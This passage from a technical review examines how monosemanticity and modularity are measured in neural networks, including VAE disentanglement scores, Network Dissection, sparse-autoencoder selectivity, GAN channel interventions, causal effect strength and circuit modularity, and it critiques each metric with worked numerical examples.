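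Dead units can look selective because shares hide the size of a response. A passive latent dimension hardly moves, but its average changes might be 0.0020, 0.0002, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0001. The shares are then 0.80, 0.08 and three times 0.04, and the concentration is 3.3, which looks fairly selective. The weighting in DCI disentanglement keeps such units from affecting the average much, but it doesn't keep them off a list of monosemantic dimensions. One has to remove them first, by a rule that doesn't involve selectivity, such as a minimum KL divergence.

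Studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) differ in how they handle dead features, which no image activates. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, give these features a score of 0 and leave zeros out of their averages. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, count only features that separate at least one labelled class from other images better than chance. This rule excludes dead features, but also active features that respond to something nobody labelled.

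### Single dimensions and single neurons

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) also drew on completeness to compare VAEs with the brain in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They used recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain, made while the animals looked at 2,100 photographs of faces, and trained β-VAEs on the same photographs. For each neuron, they fitted a lasso regression, which tends to set weak weights to zero, to predict its firing rate from the latent dimensions. The resulting score, which they call alignment, is high when one dimension has nearly all the weight and low when the weight is spread evenly.

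Alignment is the same measure as completeness, with neurons in place of factors, as the same group's preprint, *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons* (2020), acknowledges in a footnote. One dimension can predict many neurons without lowering the score.

To see how high a score they could expect, Higgins and colleagues took subsets of neurons, each about as numerous as the β-VAE's informative dimensions, and aligned them with the full population. Even these subsets scored below 1, because several neurons often had similar preferences. The 51 β-VAEs scored about as high as the subsets. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43), but that doesn't show that the scores are equal.

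Other comparisons are more convincing. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with linear mixtures of them, a control similar to random rotation, the β-VAE's scores fell almost to those of random codes with the same sparseness. The β-VAE also scored higher than ordinary VAEs, plain autoencoders, principal component analysis, a deep supervised network and a largely handcrafted model of faces. Across 400 β-VAEs with 40 values of β, alignment correlated at 0.96 with a disentanglement score computed without labels. Higgins and colleagues also reconstructed faces that the β-VAE had never seen from as few as twelve neurons, each of which predicted one dimension. In the preprint, the next-best models needed twice as many neurons.

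This is good evidence that the axes of the two codes coincide, but much weaker evidence that each unit in either code has a single meaning. A neuron and a dimension can match perfectly while both respond to the same mixture of age and hairstyle. Higgins and colleagues asked 300 people to label the β-VAE's 11 informative dimensions from a list of 17 options. On average, 32.1% agreed on a label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% for the least clear dimension to 70.5% for the clearest.

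In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) report that raters could interpret most dimensions of a similar model and that these dimensions predicted human brain scans well. Such scans pool the activity of many neurons, so they cannot confirm a match with single cells.

### Overlap with labelled regions

*Network Dissection* scores a convolutional channel by comparing the regions where it is most active with the regions that show a given concept. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by their combined area. This requires masks that outline each concept, though no factor has to vary on its own. Newly generated images come without masks, so a segmentation network usually has to produce them, and its errors affect the score.

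At the published IoU threshold of 0.04, a channel can be associated with a concept and still activate mostly elsewhere. Suppose trees cover 2% of the pixels in a set of images and the channel's strongest activations cover 0.5%. The IoU is then at most 0.25, when all of these activations fall on trees, and about 0.004 if they fall at random. At 0.04, 19% of the strongly activated area lies on trees, nearly ten times the share expected by chance. The other four fifths lies elsewhere, and the IoU for trees doesn't identify what else activates the channel. The same channel can exceed 0.04 for several concepts.

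### What the strongest responses leave out

Researchers often judge a unit by the few images that activate it most. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined how much this leaves out. They compared several selectivity measures on 5,210 hidden units of the image classifier AlexNet, using the 721,536 photographs it had classified correctly.

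One measure was precision, the share of a unit's 60 most strongly activating images that belong to a single class. Zhou and colleagues had called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75. Another measure was class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), which Morcos and colleagues had used. It equals (μ_A − μ_B)/(μ_A + μ_B), where μ_A is the unit's average activation for one class and μ_B is its average for all other images.

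One unit had a CCMAS of 0.92 for monarch butterflies and a precision of 0.98, since 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed monarchs. But the 1,241 monarch images were spread over the unit's whole range of activation, and 72 did not activate it at all. For every unit in the sample, at most 8% of the images in a class produced higher activation than all images from other classes.

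Gale and colleagues also use made-up data to show that CCMAS can overstate or understate selectivity. A unit that stays off except for one image of a class has a CCMAS of 1. A unit that responds strongly to everything, and 0.1 more strongly to one class, has a CCMAS of 0.06 even though the images that activate it most all belong to that class. One real unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most was orangutans, at 14%.

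Gale and colleagues prefer informedness, which is the proportion of the class above a threshold minus the proportion of all other images above it, using the threshold that makes this difference largest. The monarch unit scored 0.82. They also report that over 99% of the images above this threshold were not monarchs. This mostly reflects how rare monarchs are, at about one image in 580. For example, a unit whose activation exceeds the threshold for 94% of monarchs and 12% of other images has an informedness of 0.82, but about 99% of the images above the threshold show something else. If monarchs made up half the dataset, that share would be 11%. Informedness would still be 0.82, so it is better for comparing datasets.

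Gale and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers of these classifiers contain no object detectors, though they concede that how selective a unit must be to count as one is a matter of terminology. In fairness to the older measures, the class labels that Gale and colleagues relied on can understate how selective a unit is. A unit that responds consistently to fur or wheels has low precision by class label because many classes share those features. Zhou and colleagues instead had people describe the image patches that activated each unit.

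The same applies to their test of bus detectors from *Network Dissection*. In one classifier, the unit with the highest IoU for buses, 0.11, had no buses in the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly. Another unit, with an IoU of 0.08, had buses in 58 of its top 100, although only 300 of the 100,000 photographs in the collection showed buses. The IoU figures came from a different set of images, which had labels for regions rather than whole pictures.

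The two sides also disagree about whether selective units matter. Morcos and colleagues found that units with high CCMAS were not especially important to a network's performance. Zhou and colleagues later found that removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the corresponding classes more than of others. Both findings can be true, because a unit may matter a great deal for one class in a thousand and barely affect overall accuracy. The main lesson for monosemanticity is that a unit's top 60 images are not enough to judge it. A unit that responds to orange-and-black patterns is a poor monarch detector but may still be monosemantic, and images drawn from the whole range of its activation would help show whether it is.

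### Similarity among activating images

The MonoSemanticity score (MS) needs neither factor labels nor masks. Pach and colleagues propose it in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They pass a large set of images through a separate, already trained image encoder and compute the cosine similarity sₙₘ of each pair. They also rescale the unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, which gives a weight aₙ for each image. The score is the weighted average similarity:

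MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ, summed over all pairs of different images.

The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. That must be a mistake, because a feature active on 1% of the images could then score at most 0.0001, and the reported scores reach 1.00. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) also defines the score as a weighted average.

50,000 images form 1.25 billion pairs, but we don't have to compute each pair separately. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) rewrites the sum as a quadratic form. If eₙ is the embedding of image n, scaled to length 1, the sum of aₙaₘsₙₘ over all n and m is the squared length of the vector Σ aₙeₙ. Subtracting Σ aₙ² removes the pairs of an image with itself. A high MS therefore means the embeddings of the activating images point in much the same direction.

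To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 strongest images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". In total, 71 people took part, and each of the 1,000 pairs received three answers. The majority chose the neuron with the higher MS in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 55.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1. For differences between 0.8 and 0.9, it was 93.5% according to the text and 100% according to an appendix table.

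The overall agreement figure depends on the mix of pairs, which Pach and colleagues balanced so that large differences in score were about as common as small ones. The average SAE neuron scored around 0.2, so most pairs picked at random would differ less, and agreement would probably be lower. Participants also saw only the images that activated each neuron most strongly, so they could not have noticed unrelated images that activated it moderately.

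MS depends strongly on the encoder used to measure similarity. The original neurons in the last layer of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, have an average MS of 0.0135 when the encoder is DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and 0.48 when it is a smaller CLIP model. Filus and Pokuciński attribute such gaps to the geometry of the embeddings. The average similarity between two of their images was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. If all embeddings share a large common component, any set of images looks coherent.

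A unit that weights every image equally has an MS equal to the dataset's average similarity, so this average is the natural null baseline. The original CLIP neurons seem to score almost exactly at this baseline. If we use their average scores as the baseline, we can express other scores as a fraction of the distance from it to 1. One SAE on the same layer averages 0.19 with DINOv2 and 0.61 with CLIP. After this correction, the averages are 0.18 and 0.25, so most of the disagreement disappears. The encoders also produce fairly similar rankings. For the same pairs of neurons, scores from the small CLIP model matched the human answers about as often as scores from DINOv2 did.

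The baseline also casts some doubt on comparisons between ordinary neurons and SAE features. An ordinary CLIP neuron has some activation for nearly every image, and after rescaling, a typical image may well have a weight near the middle of the range. Almost every pair of images then contributes to the score, which stays near the baseline whichever images activate the neuron most. With DINOv2, the standard deviation of the score across the original neurons was only about 0.0002. An SAE feature is zero for most images, so its score reflects the few that activate it. Part of the gap in scores therefore comes from how MS treats dense activations.

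Very rare features have the opposite problem. If only two images activate a feature, its MS is the similarity of that single pair, so two near-duplicate photographs would score almost 1. This may explain why the widest SAEs, with 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, had both the best scores (1.00) and many of the worst (below −0.10).

Measuring selectivity with the same encoder that is being explained is partly circular. An SAE feature corresponds to a direction in that encoder's embedding, so images that activate the feature strongly tend to share a component there, whether or not a person would see what they have in common. *Beyond the Hard Budget* uses the same encoder for both, whereas Pach and colleagues used a different one, as *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out.

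Filus and Pokuciński measure selectivity without the external encoder. For each feature, they take the images that activate it and compare which other features are active in each. The score for a pair of images is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. With DINOv3, the encoder least prone to inflated similarities, their measure correlated with MS at more than 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. One DINOv3 feature that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food scored 0.05 by their measure and about 0.3 by MS.

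But a shared context is not the same as a single meaning. A feature that responds to redness in cars, apples and sunsets could score badly on both measures and still be monosemantic in the sense of the response matrix. A feature that responds to both beaks and feathers could score well even though it has two meanings, because beaks and feathers usually occur together.

### What sparsity alone can produce

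A null baseline should also show how much selectivity a method produces without learning anything about the concepts. Benson and colleagues built one for SAEs trained on embeddings of satellite images. They fixed the decoder's directions at random and trained only the encoder. This control is as sparse as an ordinary SAE, but its directions are meaningless.

They then counted how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland, each unit could help identify. The median dimension of the original embedding matched 12 groups, while 88% of the trained SAE's features matched at most one. But most of those features matched no group at all, and the random-decoder control did about as well. The trained SAEs were clearly better only at reconstruction, leaving about one eighth as much variance unexplained as the control. Sparsity therefore accounted for most of the apparent selectivity in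 these embeddings. The proportion may differ for the features of an image generator, so an SAE study there needs its own random-decoder control.

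## Testing whether a unit controls the factor it is said to represent

A unit that responds to a single factor can still change others when someone edits it, as the example of dimensions 3 and 7 showed. In one simple case we can calculate these side effects from the response matrix. If a model is linear, has as many dimensions as factors and reconstructs perfectly, the decoder has to undo the encoder, so its matrix is the inverse of the response matrix. For that example, where dimension 7 equals wall colour and dimension 3 equals object size plus half of wall colour, this gives:

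| Unit | Response to wall colour | Response to object size | Effect on wall colour | Effect on object size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Dimension 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each entry of an inverse depends on the whole matrix, so changing dimension 7 can have a side effect of any size even if that dimension responds only to wall colour. If dimension 3 contained object size plus three times the wall colour, raising dimension 7 by 1 while holding dimension 3 fixed would shrink the object by 3. But if every dimension responds to a different single factor, the matrix is diagonal once we order its rows, and so is its inverse. Selectivity across a whole code is therefore better evidence of control than selectivity in one unit. Real decoders are nonlinear, lose detail and may ignore one of two dimensions that carry the same information, so researchers still have to test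 control directly.

### Changing the code and reading the picture

For dimension 7 of the room model, the test has four steps:

1. Encode several hundred rooms and decode each code unchanged.
2. Change dimension 7 by a fixed amount in each code, leave the other nine dimensions alone and decode again.
3. Estimate all six factors in both decoded pictures.
4. For each factor, average the absolute difference between the two estimates and divide it by the factor's standard deviation.

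The results form one row of a control matrix, the counterpart of the response matrix. Both pictures in the comparison are decoded. The original photograph is sharper than either, so using it would count the lost detail as an effect of changing dimension 7. The new value of dimension 7 should also stay within the range that the encoder produces for real images.

The estimates in step 3 must not come from the VAE's own encoder. If we raise dimension 7 by 1 in the example above and encode the new picture, dimension 3 changes by −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Only dimension 7 changes in the encoder's output, even though the object in the picture is smaller.

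With computer-drawn scenes, one can train a separate network to estimate the factors from rendered images, or search for the renderer settings that produce the closest match to the decoded picture. Some factors, such as the average colour of the wall's pixels, can be computed without a network.

Suppose the edit changes wall colour by 0.9 standard deviations, object size by 0.06 and the other four factors by 0.01 each. The intended change is 90% of the total. The 0.06 could be a real side effect or an error in the size estimate. If the estimate also moves by 0.05 on rendered images in which only the wall colour changes, most of the 0.06 is measurement error.

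### Removing units and inserting them

An edit can test whether a unit is necessary or sufficient for a factor. The unit is necessary if removing it makes the factor disappear or stop varying, and sufficient if switching it on produces the factor. For example, if a model has two channels that can each produce a window, each channel is sufficient but not necessary, because switching on either one adds a window but removing only one changes nothing.

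Testing a unit by removing it requires a definition of removal. A VAE dimension has no "off" position, because zero is its average value under the prior. If only one dimension encodes wall colour in a VAE trained on images of rooms, setting that dimension to its average in every code should give all the rooms the same wall colour. In *GAN Dissection*, removing a channel means setting its feature map to zero, and inserting it means setting it to the average value it has where the object being studied appears. A segmentation network then marks the object's pixels in the resulting image.

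The paper combines the insertion and removal tests into one measure, the average causal effect, which is the share of pixels showing the object after insertion, minus the share after removal, divided by the usual share. This measure can hide the difference between necessity and sufficiency. Suppose trees usually cover 10% of the picture. One set of channels raises this to 14% when inserted and lowers it to 4% when removed. Another raises it to 20% when inserted and has no effect when removed. Both have an average causal effect of 1, though the second set isn't necessary for trees.

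Objects tended to depend on several channels, so the method searches for sets of channels. It gives each channel in a layer a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights to increase the average causal effect while penalizing large weights, and keeps the 20 channels with the highest weights. The results are evidence about groups of 20 channels, and a single channel in a group may have little effect on the object or may also affect something else.

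Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed the 20 channels that best matched trees from a GAN trained on pictures of churches. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and the generator filled in walls and windows that trees had hidden. These channels clearly help produce trees, but the generator still produced nearly half of the tree area without them.

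Some objects were harder to remove than others. In a GAN trained on conference rooms, turning off the 20 channels chosen for people, curtains or windows, out of a layer's 512, erased most of those objects. Turning off the sets for tables and chairs only made these objects smaller or sparser. Windows were difficult to erase from bedrooms, although they were easy to erase from conference rooms. *GAN Dissection* suggests that the generator has learned to produce some objects as a required part of a type of scene. Redundancy may also explain the difficulty, since one layer of a living-room GAN had 65 channels that matched sofas, and turning off 20 would leave 45.

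In the best-controlled of these experiments, the researchers hand-picked 20 channels that were most active in images with obvious visual defects. Removing them lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random channels left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired images to the originals in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for the random removals. This difference suggests that the improvement depended on which channels were removed.

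Bau and colleagues forced 20 door channels to a high value at one location at a time. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size and style suited the façade, and locations over existing windows worked especially well. The edit had almost no effect in the sky or on a tree. *GAN Dissection* traces the edit through the later layers and finds that its effect grows much more near buildings than near trees or sky. The door channels are therefore sufficient for a door only where the later layers allow one. The edit of dimension 7 in the room model likewise needs to be repeated across object shapes, sizes and viewing angles, because an average could hide a setting in which it does nothing.

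The accuracy of the segmentation network limits all these results. The network that Bau and colleagues used reached an average intersection over union of only 23.4% on objects, and *GAN Dissection* shows it mislabelling the distorted images of an older GAN. The same network also helped to choose the channels. If it labels hedges as trees, the method will select hedge channels as tree channels, and removing them will appear to reduce trees. A second network, trained on other data, would give a better test of the edited images.

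### Single channels in StyleGAN2

*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) provides evidence about individual channels in StyleGAN2, a GAN that converts its random vector into an intermediate code of 512 numbers, called w. Each layer computes its own style parameters from w, one per channel, which set how strongly that channel varies. Changing one style parameter alters a single channel, whereas changing one coordinate of w alters the style parameters of every layer. A generator of 1024 × 1024 faces has 9,088 style parameters, of which 6,048 apply to the feature maps and 3,040 only adjust colour over large parts of the picture.

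To find channels with local effects, Wu and colleagues computed how sensitive each part of an image was to each style channel, then identified which region, such as hair or mouth, overlapped most with the most sensitive area. They counted a channel as locally active if the same region ranked first in most of 1,000 images and the runner-up ranked first at most half as often. For faces, 1,871 channels (30.9%) qualified, compared with 15.3% of channels for cars and 7.8% for bedrooms.

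A local effect may still involve several factors, and some local channels had no clear meaning. Of the 20 most localised channels for each facial region, the researchers judged 19 meaningful for eyebrows but only 6 for ears, though they call these judgements subjective.

They also searched for channels that control 26 named attributes, such as smiling or grey hair. For each attribute, they took 1,000 images that had it, ranked the channels by how far and how consistently the style parameters differed from the average, and looked at the results of editing the top 30. For 16 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute by itself, and for 14 of these the top-ranked channel did. No channel in the top 30 cleanly controlled any of the other 10, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Single-channel control is therefore common in this model but far from universal, and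 it depends on how one divides a face into attributes.

Wu and colleagues measure side effects with Attribute Dependency. They edit an image towards a target attribute until a classifier's score for that attribute changes by a set amount, then average the changes in the other classifiers' scores, each divided by that score's usual spread. Fixing the target change makes methods comparable, since a method that barely alters the target would otherwise seem to have few side effects. The single channels had lower Attribute Dependency than two earlier editing methods, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, for all three attributes tested (gender, grey hair and lipstick).

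The printed formula has no absolute values, so a rise in one attribute could cancel a fall in another. It was presumably meant to use the size of each change. A more basic problem is that the classifiers were trained on celebrity photographs in which attributes occur together. A classifier for "young" may react to grey hair itself, and that reaction would count as a side effect even if the rest of the face stayed the same.

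Editing a real photograph is harder because someone must first find a code that reproduces it. Wu and colleagues obtained the closest reproductions by adjusting the style parameters directly, but edits to those codes looked the least natural. A channel may control grey hair without affecting other features in the codes that the generator normally receives, but behave differently in other codes.

### Causal effect strength

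For VAEs, Roy and colleagues proposed a summary that needs neither classifiers nor factor labels. The causal effect strength (CES) of latent dimension i is

CES(i) = E[‖D(z) − D(z̃ᵢ)‖²],

where D is the decoder, z is an image's code and z̃ᵢ is the same code with dimension i set to a new value. In the original version of 2025, the new values run from −3 to 3, a range that covers 99.7% of a standard normal distribution.

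A CES well above zero shows that the decoder uses the dimension, but not which factor the dimension changes, because CES adds up pixel differences wherever they occur. Suppose one dimension changes only wall colour and moves 1,600 pixels by 0.1 each, for a sum of squares of 1,600 × 0.01 = 16. A second dimension changes the object's size and shape together and moves 100 pixels by 0.4 each, for a sum of 100 × 0.16 = 16. The two have the same CES, though only the first controls a single factor. Roy and colleagues concede that moving a large object and slightly changing the colour of a wide area can produce similar values.

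In 2026, Roy and colleagues changed the formula to the average absolute difference per output value. Under this formula, the wall dimension scores four times as high as the mixed one. CES values from the two papers are therefore not comparable. For an ordinary VAE on dSprites, they report averages of 8.231 and 0.168.

The 2026 paper also adapts the sweep to each dimension. A dimension may occupy only a small part of the range from −3 to 3, and the decoder's output for values far outside that part is weak evidence of its normal behaviour. The calibrated sweep uses 51 values, from three effective standard deviations below the mean to three above it. The effective standard deviation, σ_eff, is either the spread of the dimension's mean across images or the noise the encoder typically adds for one image, whichever is larger.

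If the decoder is roughly linear, the difference between images grows in proportion to the edit, so the fixed sweep exaggerates the effect by a factor of 1/σ_eff, or tenfold at σ_eff = 0.1. The paper gives a second example in which a dimension with a variance of 0.01 is tested 300 standard deviations from its mean. That figure should be 30, because the standard deviation is 0.1 and the test value is 3. Dividing 3 by the variance gives 300.

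Tenfold errors should be rare in a well-trained VAE. An active dimension can have a noise level of 0.1 for each image, but its means then usually differ between images by about 1, so σ_eff is also about 1. If the codes of the whole dataset match the standard normal prior, the variance of the means and the average noise variance sum to 1. At least one of them must be ½ or more, so σ_eff is at least about 0.71, and the fixed sweep exaggerates by a factor of 1.4 at most.

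For σ_eff to equal 0.1, neither spread can exceed 0.1. If both are 0.1 and the average is zero, the dimension's KL term is about 1.8 nats. Multiplying the dimension by seven and having the decoder undo the scaling would preserve the same information and reduce the KL term to about 0.35 nats. A stronger KL penalty favours this rescaling more, yet Roy and colleagues describe a σ_eff of about 0.1 as common under strong KL regularisation. Publishing σ_eff for each dimension would show how much the calibration matters in a given model.

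### Effect strength and reconstruction quality

CES also depends heavily on how well the model reconstructs its data. The 2026 study covered 75 models, combining five architectures, three seeds and five datasets (four tabular datasets and dSprites). The correlation between CES and mean squared reconstruction error was −0.886, so a linear fit on the error accounts for about 78% of the variance in CES. In the most extreme case, β-VAEs trained on census data had twice the reconstruction error of ordinary VAEs and an average CES of 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for the ordinary VAEs. The β-VAEs' decoders hardly used the code, so CES could not distinguish the roles of individual dimensions.

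Roy and colleagues reply that poor reconstruction is the mechanism and not a confound. A strong KL penalty limits the information in the code, the decoder then reconstructs badly, and editing the code changes little. They offer three observations in support:

- On a dataset of credit records, three architectures had errors of about 0.25 but CES values of 0.160, 0.157 and 0.183.
- On dSprites, all architectures had similar errors, yet CES still differed between them.
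- The ranking of architectures by CES stayed the same after the removal of the part that reconstruction error predicts, although the differences shrank.

The dSprites argument is weak. The paper credits that dataset with 9 of 11 significant comparisons between architectures, but those tests pooled all five datasets. The published dSprites averages also follow the general pattern, in that the architecture with the highest error has the lowest CES and the one with the second-highest error has the second-lowest. The correlation between error and CES is roughly −0.85, based on only five points.

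The errors, between 0.245 and 0.271, are puzzling because the pixels are 0 or 1, according to the paper, and on that scale a uniformly grey picture has an error of exactly 0.25. Either the scale was different or these models reconstructed images about as well as such a picture would, in which case their CES values are weak evidence of how a working VAE encodes shapes.

The causal chain that Roy and colleagues describe is plausible, but a low CES is still ambiguous. It may mean that a dimension has no role, or that the decoder reconstructs poorly overall. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting reconstruction error alongside CES. Comparing dimensions within one model avoids part of the problem, because the dimensions share a decoder.

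### Intervention specificity

Roy and colleagues designed their second measure, intervention specificity, to show how focused an effect is. They divide the squared change at each pixel by the total, so that the values add up to 1, and compute the entropy H of this distribution. Specificity is 1/(H + ε), where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

We can convert the score into an effective number of pixels, since an even change across n pixels has an entropy of ln n. An ordinary VAE on dSprites scored 0.19 in the 2025 study. That gives an entropy H of about 5.26, which corresponds to e^5.26, or about 190 of the 4,096 pixels. This assumes natural logarithms, but the paper doesn't specify the base. With base 2, the score would correspond to about 38 pixels.

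Specificity measures the area that changes, so a dimension that controls only one factor can score low if that factor covers a large area. If the wall fills 40% of a 64 × 64 picture, a dimension that changes only wall colour affects about 1,640 pixels, and its specificity is 1/ln 1,640, or 0.135. This is only slightly above the lowest possible score, 0.120, which a dimension gets by changing the whole picture evenly. A dimension that changes both the size and the shape of the object might affect 150 pixels around its outline and score 0.20, higher than the wall dimension even though it controls two factors.

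Specificity scores are also hard to compare between the two papers. The dSprites scores in the 2026 paper were about 0.04, which is below the minimum possible under the 2025 formula with either kind of logarithm, so the calculation must have changed. Neither version measures whether a dimension controls a single factor; that requires a control matrix.

### Robustness to changes in other factors

Roy and colleagues contrast their work with *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2019), in which Suter and colleagues studied invariance. To calculate their interventional robustness score, Suter and colleagues hold one factor fixed, change the others and record the largest resulting shift in the unit's average value. They divide this by the largest shift when every factor may change, and subtract the result from 1. If dimension 7 can move by up to 1.5 from its average when every factor may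 change, but by no more than 0.15 while wall colour stays fixed, its score for wall colour is 1 − 0.15/1.5 = 0.9.

Because the score uses the largest shift, a rare combination of factors can lower it even when the average shift is small. But "interventional" refers to changes in the factors, and the score measures how the code responds to them. In the linear example at the start of this section, dimension 7 would score a perfect 1, although raising it by hand also shrinks the object.

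### Selective units and important units

Morcos and colleagues found that class-selective units were not especially important in classifiers that had already been trained. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) instead changed selectivity during training. They found that discouraging it did little harm to accuracy and sometimes helped, while encouraging it reduced accuracy.

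Bau and colleagues found that removing a few units can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy on one class while barely changing its overall accuracy. They removed units from the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier and tested how well it could still tell each type of scene from all the others. Removing four of the 512 units lowered accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units for ski resorts lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy across all 365 types of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy for ski resorts was 77.7%.

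The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Such units can respond to one concept and still have low class selectivity. Across the layer, units that were important to more classes also matched labelled concepts better. The results of Morcos and Leavitt are therefore evidence against class selectivity as a sign of importance, but much weaker evidence against monosemantic units.

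They apply even less directly to generators, which have no single accuracy measure. If we judged importance by how realistic the images look, the tree channels in the church GAN would seem unimportant, because the images looked about as realistic without them, even though more than half of the tree area had gone. A classifier can also ignore any factor that doesn't help to separate its classes, whereas a VAE that fails to represent wall colour has reconstruction error at every pixel of the wall.

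## Measuring circuit modularity

A claim that wall colour has its own circuit in the room model needs evidence from the layers on either side of dimension 7. "Modular" can mean at least three things here, and a network can have one of the properties without the others:

- Structural modularity means that connections are dense or strong within groups of units and sparse or weak between them. One can measure it from the weights without showing the network a single picture.
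- Functional modularity means that different units respond to different factors. Measuring it requires pictures in which the factors change.
- Counterfactual modularity means that one can replace the activations of part of the network with those from another picture without disturbing what the rest contributes. Measuring it requires running the altered network.

An encoder split into two halves with no connections between them has perfect structural modularity, but each half may still encode all six factors if both receive the whole image.

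### Structural modules that share functions

The usual structural measure, Q, is the share of connections that lie inside groups, minus the share one would expect if the connections were random but each unit kept the same number of them. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks in which they could set Q directly. Each network had two groups of 100 neurons. All possible connections existed within a group, but only a fraction p of those between groups. The share inside groups is then 1/(1 + p), and the share expected by chance is ½, so

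Q = 1/(1 + p) − ½ = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

For two equal groups, Q is 0 when the groups are fully connected to each other and approaches 0.5 as the connections between them disappear. The maximum for g equal groups is 1 − 1/g, so a Q of 0.45 is close to the maximum for two groups but not to the maximum of 0.8 for five.

Each group saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The groups could solve this by each recognising its own digit and sending the other a single bit, odd or even. Béna and Goodman then measured in three ways whether the groups had specialised:

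1. They passed each group's output through a bottleneck of five neurons, retrained only the connections after it, and tested how accurately the group could name each digit.
2. They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best recognised one digit, and counted how many of these belonged to each group.
3. They kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how strongly a group's activity in the two cases correlated.

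Each method gives one value for the group's own digit and one for the other group's digit. The specialisation score is the difference between them divided by their sum. A group with 95% accuracy on its own digit and 90% on the other scores 0.03. If its accuracy on the other digit is instead at chance, about 10%, it scores 0.81.

The first two methods could have indicated specialisation where there was none. Without the bottleneck, a retrained readout classified the digits very well even when the recurrent weights inside the group were random. Searches for subsets of weights can also succeed in untrained networks, so Béna and Goodman checked that the subsets performed substantially better in trained networks.

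All three scores rose with Q, but the readout and correlation scores rose only once Q exceeded 0.49. Above that value, p is below 0.01, so each direction has fewer than 100 of its 10,000 possible connections. The weight-based score started to rise earlier, but rose little until Q reached about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, with about 1,760 connections in each direction, the groups showed little or no specialisation.

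Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found the same pattern in groups of 25 neurons by switching off one group. Groups specialised more when they had few neurons or few connections to each other, when each received only its own digit, and when both fed into a shared output layer. They specialised less when the two digits were often the same. If each group had its own output layer, one group often determined every decision, which required it to recognise both digits.

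Specialisation also changed as the network ran. In networks with many connections between the groups, it dropped as soon as the groups began to communicate, and with noisy inputs it kept falling afterwards. A single score can therefore be misleading for any network that runs in many steps, including the denoising network of a diffusion model.

These small networks classify digits rather than generate images. Béna and Goodman note that specialisation may have appeared so late because only one bit needed to be exchanged. The experiments show that structural modules need not specialise, but they don't measure how often modules in image generators fail to do so. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which forcing the weights into clusters reduced accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles. When groups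 of neurons instead competed for inputs during training, their activity came to correlate with particular classes of input, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Swapping channels between two pictures

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, define modularity by what happens when one part of a generator changes. A group of channels in a layer is modular if every activation pattern the group can produce can occur together with every pattern the remaining channels can produce. Equivalently, the set of patterns for the whole layer is the Cartesian product of the set for the group and the set for the remaining channels.

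Suppose one group of channels encodes whether the wall is red or blue, and the rest encode whether the object is small or large. The group is modular if all four combinations can occur, even if 90% of blue walls come with large objects. If a blue wall never occurs with a small object, the group isn't modular, and forcing that combination gives the later layers an input that never otherwise occurs. This criterion, like the theories of Dorrell and Simon and their colleagues, depends on which combinations can occur and doesn't require the factors to be independent.

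Besserve and colleagues prove that if a group is modular, any change that keeps it within its own set of patterns produces a picture the model could already generate. They call such a change faithful. An ordinary generator, in which every latent dimension can influence every channel, will rarely meet the condition for modularity exactly. If both parts of the layer carry information about wall colour, for example, the pattern in one limits the patterns possible in the other, so neither is modular.

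Their practical test, which they call hybridization, works as follows:

1. Draw two random codes and generate pictures A and B from them.
2. Choose a group of channels in one layer. Take the feature maps of these channels from the run that produced B, and those of all other channels from the run that produced A.
3. Pass this mixture through the remaining layers to get a hybrid picture.

If the chosen channels form a module for hair, the hybrid should show A's face with B's hair. Averaging the absolute difference between the hybrid and A at each pixel, over many pairs, produces an influence map showing where in the image the channels have an effect.

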